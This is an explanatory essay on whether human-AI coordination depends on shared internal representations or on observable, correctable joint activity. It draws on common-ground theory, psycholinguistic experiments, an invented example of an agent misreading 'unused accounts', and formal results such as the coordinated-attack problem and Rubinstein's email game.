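# Does human-AI coordination require shared internal representations or only successful joint activity?

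## What exactly is in dispute?

In human–AI coordination, the actions of a person and an AI system fit together to produce a result that depends on both. The AI system is usually an agent, a program that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a database or a code repository. Most agents are built on large language models. Linguists, psychologists, roboticists and computer scientists have studied how partners work together. Most of their evidence concerns pairs of people, some of it pairs of AI agents, and rather less of it a person paired with a machine.

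The two camps disagree about why joint work succeeds. The representation camp holds that partners succeed because they have matching beliefs and concepts and know that they do. The activity camp holds that partners succeed because each can see, predict and correct what the other does, regardless of what goes on inside them. These positions overlap. Joint activity theory, a leading framework on the activity side, lists common ground (roughly, what partners know and take each other to know) alongside the partners' ability to predict and redirect one another, as *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) explains. The camps therefore disagree about how much shared beliefs contribute to success, and much of that disagreement depends on what people mean by "shared" and "need".

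### Coordination, miscoordination, representation

Malone and Crowston (1990) defined coordination as managing the interdependencies between activities in pursuit of a goal, a standard definition that *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) adopts. One activity's output may be another's input, or two activities may use the same resource or have to happen at related times. The paper distinguishes coordination from cooperation. Drivers coordinate when they settle on a side of the road, and they cooperate when they stick to it even though crossing over would let them pass the car in front.

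Beliefs are not part of that definition, or of the usual psychological definitions of joint action, which Butterfill (2017), in *Coordinating Joint Action*, describes as "neutral on representations and processes". Two people who swing their arms in time perform a joint action on Butterfill's definition, whatever either of them is thinking. This neutrality is worth keeping, because defining "coordination" to include shared beliefs would settle the dispute by stipulation in favor of those who think shared representations are required.

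Miscoordination is the failure of a joint task because the partners' actions do not fit together, though each could do their own part. If the task fails because one agent cannot write a database query, that is not miscoordination. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds that the partners must have the same objective, as team-mates who win or lose together do. Two people competing for a single prize do not qualify, even though each wants to win. The failure is called conflict when objectives differ, and collusion when agents work together although people wanted them to compete.

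An internal representation is a state inside a person or a model that stands for something and guides what the person or model does. Researchers often use the word more loosely. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes a permissive usage in which any internal state that carries information about a thing represents it, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. Researchers who use the word more strictly also ask whether the information is relevant to the system's goals, whether the rest of the system can read its format, and whether the system uses it. For example, the signal leaving the retina contains the information needed to identify the object in view, but the brain has to process the signal much further before that information is easy to read. Actual use matters most for coordination, because a distinction inside an agent's network doesn't help its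 partner if it has no effect on the agent's actions.

Saying that an agent "understands" or "means" something is shorthand here. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) uses such words only for the representations an agent maintains and the actions it produces. It also distinguishes between human mental models, machine representations and visible compatibility of action. A claim about any one of these three needs its own evidence.

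### An invented example: the unused accounts

Suppose a person who runs an online shop asks an agent to remove "unused accounts", meaning accounts with no orders. The agent takes the phrase to mean accounts with no recent login. In the first 1,000 accounts, both definitions cover the same 40. The agent removes them, and the person looks through the list, finds nothing wrong and tells the agent to carry on. In a later batch, the person's definition covers 45 accounts and the agent's covers 120.

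The agent removes at least 75 accounts that have orders, because at most 45 of the 120 accounts it removes are the right ones. If none of the 120 are right, it removes 120 wrong accounts and leaves all 45 right ones in place.

This is still miscoordination, although one could argue that the agent was in effect pursuing a different objective. The agent used the login rule because that was how it interpreted the person's request. It could have run either query from the start, and it would switch rules if told of the mistake. If their aims really conflicted, explaining what the person wanted would not make the agent want it too.

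### What "shared" can mean

The plainest meaning of "shared representation" is **same content**: the partners believe the same thing about the task. Martínez (2025) explains in *Mental Representation* that content is whatever a representation stands for or is about. The person and the agent in the example attach different contents to "unused", so in this sense they do not share a representation of the job.

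Partners have the **same format** when their concepts divide the world in the same way, whatever each believes about the task. Researchers test for this by giving two systems the same inputs and checking whether inputs that produce similar internal responses in one system also do so in the other. The resulting score measures representational similarity. Sucholutsky and colleagues ask, in a survey quoted in *Representation Fidelity* (2026), whether this similarity translates into similar behaviour.

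It can be shown mathematically that a single neural network's behaviour does not determine its internal representation. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) studies a network with two layers of weights, which turns an input $x$ into an output $W_2 W_1 x$. The network's internal representation is its hidden activity, $W_1 x$. For any invertible matrix $Q$, replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$ changes the hidden activity to $QW_1x$, but the output is $W_2 Q^{-1} Q W_1 x$, which equals the original $W_2 W_1 x$. The similarities between inputs are preserved if $Q$ only rotates the hidden activity, but generally not if it also stretches it. Braun and colleagues even chose weights that solved a sorting task perfectly while the hidden activity for the various items traced the outline of an elephant. The same representation can also produce different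 behaviour, because changing only $W_2$ leaves the hidden activity as it was. However, networks that have to withstand noise in their own weights must adopt representations that reflect the task.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) appears to contradict half of this. It proves that representational similarity is sufficient for functional similarity, though not necessary. The two results are compatible because they use the terms differently. Almudévar and Ortega call two representations similar when each contains all the information about the input that the other does, and functionally similar when a perfect reader could extract the same answers from both. Braun and colleagues look at the network's actual output, which is what matters to partners working together. An agent may store orders and logins as two separate facts,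 as the person does, and still delete by the wrong one.

The remaining meaning is **mutual awareness**, in which each partner knows that the other knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) gives the example of Betty, who emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow and then sends Barney the same message separately. Both men now believe the same thing, but neither can count on the other knowing it. If Betty had written to them jointly, they could. In *Common Ground* (2025), an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the psychologist Herbert Clark makes the same point about two friends who are to meet at the British Museum at noon. Each must expect the meeting and also believe that they both expect it, and that they both believe this.

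In the shop example, the person and the agent may share a format, but they don't share content. They also lack awareness of the difference, since each wrongly proceeds as if the other followed the same rule. If the person knew that the agent goes by logins, and the agent had a note that the person cares about orders, their contents would still differ, but they would be aware of the difference and could work around it, say by having the agent flag every account with an order. Lindley and colleagues, writing about human–agent teams, allow participants to hold different interpretations, and even disagree, provided they understand those differences well enough to coordinate.

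### Necessary, sufficient, or the best predictor of failure

People who say that coordination "requires" or "depends on" shared representations may be claiming any of three things, and evidence for one can be irrelevant to the others or even count against them.

The boldest claim is that shared representations are necessary. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in communication*, wrote about people that "all collective actions are built on common ground and its accumulation", and Clark still holds that joint activities are impossible without the right common ground. One success by partners who lack a shared representation would refute the claim, but no number of successes by partners who have one would establish it. Such a case is hard to produce, and three statements that might seem to oppose Clark do not contradict him. Rączaszek-Leonardi, Dębska and Sochanowicz (2014), in *Pooling the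 ground*, also writing about people, say that in practical coordination the partners' knowledge "need not be entirely common, as long as actions are appropriate". *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers human–robot work, says that partners need the information and physical conditions to act, "not identical internal models". Carroll, Rosson and colleagues (2005) suggest that in complex circumstances "people share activities and not merely concepts". Clark never required entirely common knowledge or identical models, and "not merely" concedes that people share concepts too. Clark's tennis players have to share the rules and a commitment to the game, but not a theory of the backhand. The claim also depends heavily on what counts as the "right" common ground. If a defender can decide that after each success, no success could refute the claim.

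Inferring a shared representation from successful coordination is common but risky. Even when one person acts alone, success may not reveal which representation they used. A fielder might catch a ball by calculating where it will land or, as Martínez recounts, by running so that the ball appears to move at constant velocity, which requires no such calculation. *Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman et al., 2025) tests the inference for partners, using simulated agents that had to invent their own signals. Some of them came to coordinate without error even though sender and receiver interpreted the signals differently. This counts against the claim that coordination requires shared representations, at least if sharing means having the same content. The same agents then could not establish successful coordination with new partners, which gives some support to the predictive claim.

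Sufficiency is the claim that partners who share a representation will coordinate. Clark's entry describes a game from Thomas Schelling that challenges this claim. Two players each name "heads" or "tails", and both win if they name the same side. They can understand the game identically, and know that they do, yet still name different sides unless something makes one answer stand out to both. Lindley and colleagues also reject sufficiency for human–agent teams, arguing that representing context is "necessary but not sufficient". Part of their evidence is a finding by Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) that giving agents files of background context raised costs and did not generally improve task success. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because an agent can have access to a file without forming a representation that guides what it does.

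The predictive claim is about frequencies. Suppose, with made-up figures, that pairs who agree on what the task is fail in one job out of 20, and pairs who do not agree fail in one out of four. Agreement is then neither necessary for success, since three quarters of the jobs without it succeeded, nor sufficient, since some jobs with it failed. Its absence is still a useful warning sign, because failure is five times as common without it. To show that it is the *best* warning sign, a researcher would also have to record, for the same jobs, whether the partners could see and correct each other's actions, and find that this predicts failure less well.

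Few studies are built that way. Vishwarupe, Jirotka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 designers, developers and applied AI practitioners about working with language models. In *The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work*, they argue that collaboration fails when participants cannot reliably establish shared assumptions, interpret the state of the task or repair misunderstandings efficiently. The interviews have the advantage of concerning people who work with AI, but they don't measure failure rates. The explanation could also be correct without telling us whether to look at shared assumptions, which the representation camp emphasises, or repair, which the activity camp emphasises, because it lists both as possible points of failure.

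### Before and after the second batch

After the first 1,000 accounts, the representation camp would say that the pair had been lucky. The person and the agent would already have defined "unused" differently if asked, and that difference made trouble predictable, though not its timing. The camp still has to explain the 40 correct removals. It can deny that they were real coordination, but that makes the necessity claim true by definition and therefore uninteresting. Or it can admit that the pair coordinated without agreeing on the rule, and defend only the claim about prediction. The second option seems better, and it concedes little, because the pair did share a language, a database and an idea of what removing an account involves, and that was enough for the first batch.

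The activity camp would say that the joint work had succeeded and that nothing so far needed repair. Its forecast for the next batch depends on what "successful joint activity" means. If it means the track record, 40 right out of 40, the camp would predict more of the same and be badly wrong. It could also mean that the person can see what the agent is about to do and stop it. The track record is little evidence of that, so the camp would want to know whether the agent posts its list before it deletes anything.

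After the second batch, the two camps give different diagnoses. The representation camp blames a misread word and holds that one question at the outset would have prevented the damage. The activity camp blames deletion without a preview. At least 75 of the 120 accounts have orders, so a person who opened three at random would have had at least about a 95 per cent chance of finding one that should be kept. That person could have stopped the deletion without learning which rule the agent was following.

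The representation camp can reply that an order history on the list looks wrong only to someone who knows what the request meant, and that halting the agent does not get the right 45 accounts removed. For that, the person must teach the agent the orders rule, so the repair itself ends in shared content. The activity camp can answer that the person could instead give the agent a list of the 45 accounts, and then the agent would need no rule.

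Both diagnoses are true of this case. Without the misreading there would have been no error to catch, and with a preview the person would probably have caught it. Because both safeguards were missing, we can't tell from this case alone which absence better predicts failure. That would take many cases, including some where partners misunderstand each other but can see and correct what is happening, and others where they understand each other but can't see and correct it.

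The question matters in practice because agents now work for hours with little supervision. In the long, asynchronous projects that Lindley and colleagues describe, instructions and plans stay in the repository while their significance changes. The word "unused" stayed the same between the two batches, but the accounts were different. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen observe that people who delegate coding to fleets of agents don't intend to review the result line by line. The first thousand accounts may therefore be the only ones a person ever looks at. If a mismatch in meaning predicts failure better than an overseer's inability to see and control what the agent does, an overseer with an hour to spare should spend it questioning the agent before the run starts. If the reverse is true, the hour should go into previews, pauses and a way to restore deleted accounts.

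## How does common-ground theory explain coordination?

Common-ground theory is the most fully worked-out account on the representation side. It grew out of a puzzle in which two people must meet in New York City but have not agreed on a place and cannot communicate. Any place will do if both choose it, so each has to guess what the other expects. The economist Thomas Schelling posed this problem in 1960. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis called such situations coordination problems and argued that using a language is one of them.

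Friends who keep meeting at the same spot solve the problem of where to meet by habit. *Definite reference and mutual knowledge* (Clark and Marshall, 1981) gives the example of the lost-and-found booth at Grand Central Station. On Lewis's account, the habit is a convention if each friend goes there, expects the other to go there, and prefers to go there as long as the other does. These facts must also be common knowledge, meaning that both friends know them, both know that both know them, and so on without end.

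According to Lewis, the two friends at the station don't have to reason through this whole series. He called it "a chain of implications, not of steps in anyone's actual reasoning", in words that Clark quotes in *Using Language* (1996). The friends need a basis, such as an explicit agreement, that gives each a reason to expect the meeting and shows each that the other has the same reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* credits Lewis with the first explicit analysis of common knowledge, but the version that became standard in philosophy and social science was Stephen Schiffer's endless hierarchy. Game theorists arrived at common knowledge independently and, according to *Common Knowledge, Salience and Convention* (2003), overlooked some of the most valuable parts of Lewis's theory. Psychologists did take up Lewis's idea of a basis, as Clark and Marshall's work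 shows.

Robert Stalnaker applied these ideas to ordinary conversation in 1978. He treated a speaker's presuppositions as whatever the speaker takes to be common ground. Someone who says "my sister arrives tonight" takes for granted that she has a sister and asserts only the arrival. Stalnaker modelled the common ground as the set of possibilities, $C$, that the speakers treat as still open. If the hearers accept an assertion $p$, they discard the possibilities in which $p$ is false, leaving $C \cap p$. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that many accounts of this kind treat people as ideal agents who speak without errors and hear correctly. In the shop example, the person and the agent each had their own version of $C$, and the formalism would have given neither of them a way to notice the mismatch.

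### Shared presence in place of an endless chain

Clark and Marshall told a story in which a speaker is likely to be misunderstood even though she knows that her partner knows the same fact. Ann and Bob read in the early edition of a newspaper that the Roxy cinema is showing *A Day at the Races*. The late edition corrects this to *Monkey Business*. Bob sees the correction and circles it in red. Ann later sees it and recognises Bob's circle, but Bob doesn't know that she has seen it. Now both know the right film, and Ann knows that Bob knows. Yet if she asks Bob whether he has seen "the movie showing at the Roxy tonight", he will probably think of *A Day at the Races*, because he believes her information is out of date.

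If Bob finds out that Ann has seen the correction, this gap closes, but another opens one level up if Ann doesn't know that he has found out. Clark and Marshall show how to build, for any finite number of levels, a story in which checking that many is not enough. A speaker would therefore seem to need infinitely many checks before using a phrase that people produce within seconds.

Clark and Marshall thought that checking only the first three or four levels would rarely cause errors, but they doubted that people do this. In one study they cite, no more than half of twelve-year-olds could describe even the simplest case of one person thinking about a second person's thoughts about the first. Yet children of six to eight seem to use phrases like "the dog" appropriately much of the time. There are also many propositions to check. In an encyclopedia entry, Clark counts 30 in the first four levels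 for two people and more than 11,000 for ten.

The alternative is to look for a single piece of evidence that supports the whole chain. Ann and Bob sit across a table with a candle between them, and each sees the other looking at it. If Ann assumes that Bob is paying attention and would reason as she does, she can treat the candle as mutually known without working through any levels. Clark and Marshall adapted a schema from Lewis to say what such evidence must do. Ann and Bob mutually know that $p$ if some state of affairs $G$ holds such that:

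1. Ann and Bob have reason to believe that $G$ holds.
2. $G$ indicates to both of them that each has reason to believe this.
3. $G$ indicates to both of them that $p$.

In the example, $G$ is the scene at the table and $p$ is that there is a candle on it. The weaker the evidence, the more the partners have to assume. Two people who establish that they are both psychiatrists can take a great deal of psychiatry as common ground without having witnessed anything together, provided that every psychiatrist knows it. Partners who are physically together also have to make assumptions, because a trainee may look at the same endoscope image as a surgeon without recognising the structure that matters. *Dissecting Common Ground* examines an operating-room case in which the participants had to repair a reference of this kind.

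The schema removes the infinite labour, but it doesn't guarantee that the partners are right. In *Using Language*, Clark writes that people act on their individual beliefs about what is common ground. He imagines holding a shell on a beach and assuming that he and his son both take it for a snail shell, while his son assumes that they both take it for a conch. Neither notices anything wrong until Clark later mentions "the snail shell" and his son asks which one he means. Until then, they could have carried it home together successfully. So although Clark holds that joint action depends on common ground, partners can be mistaken about part of that ground for as long as the mistake doesn't matter to what they are doing.

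### Presentation, acceptance and effort

People therefore need a way to check whether they have understood each other, which Clark and Brennan call grounding. In a recorded exchange they use as an example, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car, stumbling slightly on the last word. Barbara pauses and says "have a car?" Alan confirms with "yeah", and Barbara answers "no".

Alan's question is a *presentation*. It doesn't yet count as having asked Barbara anything, because she may not have noticed it, may have noticed without hearing the words, or may have heard the words without understanding them. Her query shows that she is unsure of the last phrase. The *acceptance* of Alan's question includes her query and his "yeah", and is complete only when she begins to answer. Her "no" both answers the question and gives Alan evidence that she has understood it. If every acknowledgment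 needed its own acknowledgment, the process would never end, but a relevant next turn serves as evidence of understanding without adding a separate step.

Partners stop checking when they believe that they have understood each other "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". Gossip needs little checking, but callers to British directory enquiries repeated the number back to the operator more than 70 per cent of the time. Repetition suits telephone numbers because the caller needs the exact digits. It would have been useless in the shop, where an agent that replied "removing unused accounts" would have echoed the person's words and hidden the mismatch. Clark and Brennan list other techniques for making sure that two people are referring to the same thing, such as offering an alternative description. Asking "Accounts with no recent login?" would have exposed the difference in a single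 turn.

People don't always use that turn to check, because checking takes effort. Clark and Brennan argue that partners follow *least collaborative effort*: they try to minimise the work that both of them do between the start of a contribution and its acceptance. This explains why speakers say "what's his name", start sentences they can't finish and offer a description in a questioning tone to see whether it will do. An older principle held that they should instead find the shortest phrase that lets the listener pick out the right thing. A rough description may require little effort from the speaker and one question from the listener, whereas a perfect one would take a long time to compose, or be impossible if the speaker doesn't know what the listener knows. On this account, a vague first request is reasonable if the partner is likely to ask about it, but it creates more work if the partner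 guesses.

How hard it is to ask for clarification depends on the medium. Clark and Brennan list eight features that a medium may have. Face-to-face conversation has six of them: the partners share a place, can see each other, can hear each other, receive words as the other produces them, can send signals simultaneously and take turns in order. Email has the other two, since readers can review a message and writers can revise it before sending. Email writers can therefore take their time over a sentence, but a misunderstanding that a nod or a frown would settle in a second face to face may take a day. Clark and Brennan expected people to put more effort into getting a message right the first time when it is harder for the other person to repair it. By the same reasoning, someone who leaves an agent to work for hours is closer to a letter writer than to a conversation partner, even if they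 sent the instruction through a chat window.

### The ice skater

The best-known evidence for the theory comes from *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986). Eight pairs of Stanford undergraduates worked with an opaque screen between partners. Each student had the same 12 tangram figures, black shapes that look vaguely like people or animals and have no standard names. One student, the director, had the figures in a target order, and the other, the matcher, had to arrange their own copies to match. They could talk as much as they liked. Each pair did this six times in about 25 minutes, with a new order each time.

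Directors used an average of 41 words per figure on the first trial and eight on the sixth. Their turns fell from 3.7 per figure to about one. One director first described a figure as looking like a person ice skating with two arms out in front. By the second trial this was "the person ice skating that has two arms?", phrased as a question, which gave the matcher a chance to object. By the sixth it was "the ice skater". Matchers asked for more description on 36 per cent of placements in the first trial and 3 per cent in the last.

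Some of the shortening within a trial occurs because a description can be shorter when fewer figures remain to be placed. If this were the whole explanation, the effect would be equally large on every trial, since the number of remaining figures always falls in the same way. But the words per figure fell by 4.6 with each successive position on the first trial and by only 0.4 on the sixth. By then the partners had settled on names for the figures, and the number of figures left made little difference.

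Practice is harder to exclude, since the directors gained experience with the shapes as well as with their partners. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs point to earlier work by Krauss and Weinheimer, in which speakers shortened their descriptions over time only if their listeners could talk back. This suggests that the shortening depends partly on listeners' replies. The experiment provides little evidence about accuracy, because the pairs made errors on only 2 per cent of placements and the experimenters told them about their mistakes after each trial.

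In the transcripts, one director referred to a figure as "your monk and my machine-gun". The partners still saw the figure differently, but each knew how the other saw it. They agreed on which card they were discussing, and the phrase worked as a name for it. So even in the central experiment for common ground, partners did not always need matching concepts of the object.

### Pacts and priming

Brennan and Clark (1996), in *Conceptual Pacts and Lexical Choice in Conversation*, argued that a name like "the ice skater" reflects a conceptual pact, a temporary agreement between particular partners on how to think of a thing. In their experiments with everyday objects, partners needed a specific term such as "loafer" to identify one shoe in a set of pictures that contained several. When a later set contained only one shoe, "shoe" would have been enough, but speakers often kept saying "loafer".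 They were more likely to return to "shoe" when they had a new partner. A speaker who cared only about being brief and clear would have switched to "shoe" with everyone.

Pickering and Garrod (2004), in *Toward a Mechanistic Psychology of Dialogue*, explain the same convergence much more simply. Hearing a word or sentence structure makes a person more likely to use it, a well-established effect called priming. Pickering and Garrod argue that priming at one level spreads to others, so that people who share words come to share sentence structures and eventually similar mental models of the situation they are discussing. This process, which they call *interactive alignment*, is largely automatic and doesn't require partners to track what the other knows. In their account, speakers reason about common ground only when simpler ways of fixing a misunderstanding have failed. In Garrod and Anderson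 (1987), players who had to describe positions in a maze came to describe it in the same way, mostly without discussing how.

Pickering and Garrod's theory requires the partners' representations to match in content, but neither partner has to know that they match. Clark's theory requires each partner to take certain things as shared, and that belief must be accurate enough for the task. Clark's theory better fits the pair who coordinated on a card that one saw as a monk and the other as a machine-gun. Pickering and Garrod's fits casual conversation, in which people copy one another's phrasing without noticing.

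Changing the partner should help to separate priming from agreement. If a speaker says "loafer" only because the word is fresh in memory, a new partner should make little difference. Brennan and Clark's finding that speakers adjust is therefore a problem for a simple priming account, though not a decisive one, because seeing a familiar partner may bring back the word without the speaker representing any agreement. The evidence from listeners is also mixed. Metzing and Brennan (2003) found that listeners were slow to find an object when a partner abandoned the name the two had been using for it, but not when a newcomer used the same new name. Barr and Keysar (2002) found that listeners benefited from an established name regardless of who was speaking. Two decades after the original paper, Ibarra and Tanenhaus (2016) still listed the extent to which pacts are partner-specific among the literature's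 main questions.

*Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog* (Brennan, 1996) reports that people also often adopted a computer system's terms, through a process that shared only some features with convergence between people. This can help people who oversee AI agents talk with them smoothly, but it can also hide misunderstandings. Priming could easily lead a shop owner and an agent to both say "unused", and their smooth conversation would not be evidence that they meant the same accounts.

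### Do listeners use common ground at all?

The psychologist Boaz Keysar raised a more basic objection. Most of what two people have in common is also known to each of them individually. A listener who correctly identifies what "the candle" refers to may have consulted common ground, or she may have just looked for a candle. In *Unconfounding Common Ground*, Keysar argued that an experiment must hold the information constant and vary only whether it is common. The original tangram study doesn't do this, because each trial added to both the partners' individual knowledge and their common ground.

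Keysar and colleagues (2000) designed a task around this distinction. A participant and a director faced each other across a set of shelves, some of which had backs that hid their contents from the director. The participant might see three candles of different sizes, the smallest of which only she could see. When the director asked for "the small candle", he could only have meant the middle-sized one. But participants often looked first at the smallest candle, and sometimes reached for it.

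In *Limits on Theory of Mind Use in Adults*, Keysar, Lin and Barr (2003) had adult participants hide an object in a paper bag themselves, which made it harder to miss that the director did not know what was inside. If the object was a roll of tape, for example, the director would then ask for "the tape", meaning a cassette in plain view. Although participants knew the director could not have meant the hidden object, 71 per cent tried to move the bag at least once in four attempts, and 46 per cent did so at least half the time. Keysar concluded that listeners start from their own point of view and use what they know about the speaker mainly to correct themselves afterwards.

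Hanna, Tanenhaus and Trueswell (2003) objected that in the candle task the hidden object, the smallest candle, fitted the words "the small candle" better than the right one did. In *The Effects of Common Ground and Perspective on Domains of Referential Interpretation*, they used shapes that fitted equally well, such as two identical red triangles, one of which only the listener knew about. Listeners looked more at the shared triangle from the earliest moments, although they still glanced at the other one sometimes.

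A later experiment by Heller, Grodner and Tanenhaus (2008) makes the reply more convincing, because it shows listeners using what the speaker couldn't see to infer what the speaker meant. The display contained a big duck, a small duck, a big box and a small box. If the speaker could see all four, a listener who heard "the big" had to wait for the noun to know which object was meant. If the small box was hidden from the speaker, the speaker had no reason to call the other box big, so the listener could infer that "the big" referred to the duck. In that case, listeners tended to look at the big duck before they heard the word "duck".

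Together, the results show that listeners use common ground even before something goes wrong, but that their private knowledge competes with it, most strongly when that knowledge happens to fit the speaker's words best. Clark's theory can accommodate this because it allows for wrong first interpretations as long as partners notice and fix them. But if people routinely begin from their own perspective, coordination depends more on grounding than on mutual knowledge, and a partner who can't see or answer what they are doing is in a worse position than Clark and Marshall's candle example would suggest.

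### What the theory predicts

The theory is easiest to test as a set of forecasts about when joint work fails and how much effort it takes.

Common-ground theory predicts that coordination fails most often when partners make different assumptions and nothing prompts them to check. Monk, in *Common ground in electronically mediated communication*, describes an imagined video call in which an architect and a client discuss a plan too large for the screen. The client scrolls to a bedroom but the architect's screen doesn't move, so "up there on the left" refers to a different place for each of them. The error arises because the client assumes that both see the same part of the plan, as people looking at the same drawing usually do, and not because either person lacks skill or knowledge of houses. Linking the two screens would prevent it. The prediction would be wrong if such mismatches caused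 no more trouble than matched assumptions do.

The theory also predicts that effort should fall and accuracy rise as partners build up a history. Research on shared mental models extends this prediction to teams, and the tangram study supports the prediction about effort. Switching partners should then undo much of the gain. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) tested this by giving experienced directors a second matcher. Newcomers who had taken part in the earlier conversation as recognised listeners needed much less explanation than those who had heard none of it. An AI agent that begins each session without a record of the last one is a new partner every time, however familiar it seems to the user. Clark adds in his encyclopedia entry that chatbots lack the biographies on which personal common ground depends. A stored record of past work can reduce this limitation, but only if the agent uses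 the record and the person knows what is in it.

The last forecast, that clarification and repair go with success, is about partners who face equally unfamiliar material. Those who can question and correct each other should do better than those who can't. Simply counting questions would be misleading, because in the tangram study requests for more description were most common on the first trial, when the pairs were least efficient, and had nearly vanished by the sixth. Schober and Clark (1989) found that people who overheard a whole tangram conversation identified the figures less accurately than the matcher who took part in it. Clark and Krych (2004) had pairs build Lego models from spoken instructions. The pairs were much slower when the director couldn't see the builder's workspace, and builders who worked from a recording made many more errors.

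Both results fit common-ground theory, because the partners who did worse had fewer ways to establish that they had understood. The results fit equally well with the view that coordination requires only successful joint activity, since a director who sees a builder reach for the wrong block can correct the reach without asking what the builder was thinking.

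## Does acting together require common knowledge?

Experiments like these do not settle the necessity claim, because a defender can say that any pair that succeeded must have had the common ground it needed. A mathematical proof is harder to dismiss. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, proved that one kind of joint action is impossible without common knowledge. The result seems to support philosophers such as Michael Bratman, who makes common knowledge a condition of acting together, and it is the strongest formal argument that coordination requires shared representations.

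### Two generals and a messenger

Two divisions of an army are camped on hills above an enemy in the valley. They win if they attack at the same time, but a division that attacks alone loses. Their generals, A and B, have no prior plan. They can communicate only through a messenger, whom the enemy may capture, and neither will attack unless sure that the other will too.

Suppose A's message "attack at dawn" reaches B. A can't tell that it did, so B sends the messenger back with an acknowledgment. The acknowledgment also arrives, but B can't tell that it did, and B knows that A won't attack without it. A would have to acknowledge the acknowledgment, and then A couldn't tell whether that message had arrived. They never reach a point where both can attack, even if every message gets through.

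The proof starts by assuming that some plan guarantees a joint attack after a certain number of deliveries. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the plan rules out attacking alone, the other general must attack even if it doesn't arrive. The generals could therefore drop the last message. The same reasoning applies to the message before it, and so on until none are left. The plan would then have to work without any messages, which is impossible because B would never have heard of the attack.

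Halpern and Moses traced the difficulty to common knowledge. Write $E\psi$ for "everyone knows $\psi$" and $E^2\psi$ for "everyone knows that everyone knows $\psi$". Then $\psi$ is common knowledge when $E^k\psi$ is true for every $k$. Let $\psi$ be "both generals are attacking", and suppose the generals follow a plan that never fails. If A attacks, A would also attack in any situation that looked the same to A. Because the plan never fails, B would be attacking in all those situations too, so A knows that both are attacking. The same goes for B, so whenever $\psi$ is true, $E\psi$ is true. Since this holds in every situation the plan allows, applying it repeatedly gives $E^2\psi$, $E^3\psi$ and the rest.

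Their other theorem shows that if messages can go missing, nothing becomes common knowledge unless it would have done so with no messages delivered. Two generals who can both see a clock have common knowledge at five that it is five, but they cannot gain common knowledge of the attack by exchanging messengers. Therefore, under any plan that guarantees that neither general attacks alone, neither ever attacks.

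Some tasks require less than common knowledge. Halpern and Moses also discuss two children with muddy foreheads, each of whom can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, which both already know, and asks whether either can prove that they are muddy. Both say no. When he asks again, both say yes, because each realises that the other would have said yes the first time if they had seen a clean forehead. The announcement helped because neither child had known that the other knew there was any mud. With $k$ muddy children, $k$ levels of "everyone knows" are enough, whereas no finite number is enough for the coordinated attack.

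### The electronic mail game

The generals insist on certainty, but the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1989 that the problem can persist even if they accept good odds. *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin, 1996) uses the two generals to explain his electronic mail game, but the story can be about shops instead.

Ada and Ben run neighbouring shops and may open late on the night of a street fair. If the fair goes ahead and both open, each gains 1. A shop that opens alone, or opens when there is no fair, loses $M$, which is larger than 1. A shop that stays closed gains and loses nothing. The chance of cancellation is $\delta$, and only Ada hears whether the fair is on. If it is, her computer emails Ben's, which automatically confirms. Hers confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message goes missing. Each message goes missing with probability $e$, which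 is smaller than $\delta$.

If Ben receives no email, either the fair is cancelled, which had probability $\delta$, or it is on and the first email was lost, which had probability $(1-\delta)e$. Cancellation is more likely, so he stays closed whatever he expects Ada to do.

Now suppose the fair is on and Ada gets no reply. Perhaps her email went missing, which had probability $e$. Or perhaps it arrived and Ben's reply went missing, which had probability $(1-e)e$. The probability that her own email is the missing one is therefore

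$$\frac{e}{e+(1-e)e}=\frac{1}{2-e}.$$

This is more than one half, however small $e$ is. A more reliable email service doesn't reassure Ada, because it makes both explanations for the silence rarer in almost the same proportion. If her email was lost, Ben has heard nothing and is closed, so Ada stays closed too.

Ben can work this out. If he has received Ada's first email but no confirmation of his reply, he assigns probability $1/(2-e)$ to the reply having been lost, in which case Ada stays closed. So he stays closed too. Ada therefore also stays closed when she has received one reply and nothing further, and the same reasoning extends to any number of messages.

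With $e$ at 1 per cent and $M$ at 9, if Ada gets no reply, she thinks it 50.3 per cent likely that Ben is closed. Even if he would open on receiving her email, she can expect to lose about 4 by opening. On nights when there is a fair, the first 17 messages all arrive 84 per cent of the time, and both shops still stay shut. In *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman (2017) imagines two generals in this position explaining to their Queen that "with only seventeen messages, we just weren't ready to attack".

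### What weaker demands allow

Morris and Shin point out that the players do better with less communication. Suppose Ada sends one email and the confirmations are switched off. She opens if there is a fair, and Ben opens if he receives her email. Opening is worthwhile for Ada if she thinks Ben will open with probability at least $M/(M+1)$, which is 90 per cent when $M$ is 9. She is 99 per cent sure that her email arrived, so her expected gain is $0.99 - 0.01 \times 9 = 0.90$. On 99 fair nights out of 100 both shops open, and on the other one Ada opens alone. The confirmations caused the trouble because a player who expected one and didn't receive it had reason to doubt that the other would open.

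*Common p-belief*, an idea from Monderer and Samet's *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (1989), explains the difference. It keeps the endless chain of common knowledge but replaces each "knows" with "is at least $p$ sure". When Ada's single email arrives, Ben is certain that it has arrived and Ada is 99 per cent sure. Because its arrival makes both of them at least 99 per cent sure that it has arrived, the figure stays at 99 per cent however many levels one adds. With endless confirmations, each further level takes another message, and the fair never becomes common p-belief for any $p$ of one half or more. A single event that is evident to both partners can therefore support a higher common p-belief than a long series of confirmations. This is the structure of Lewis's schema, with the lower standard of probability in place of certainty.

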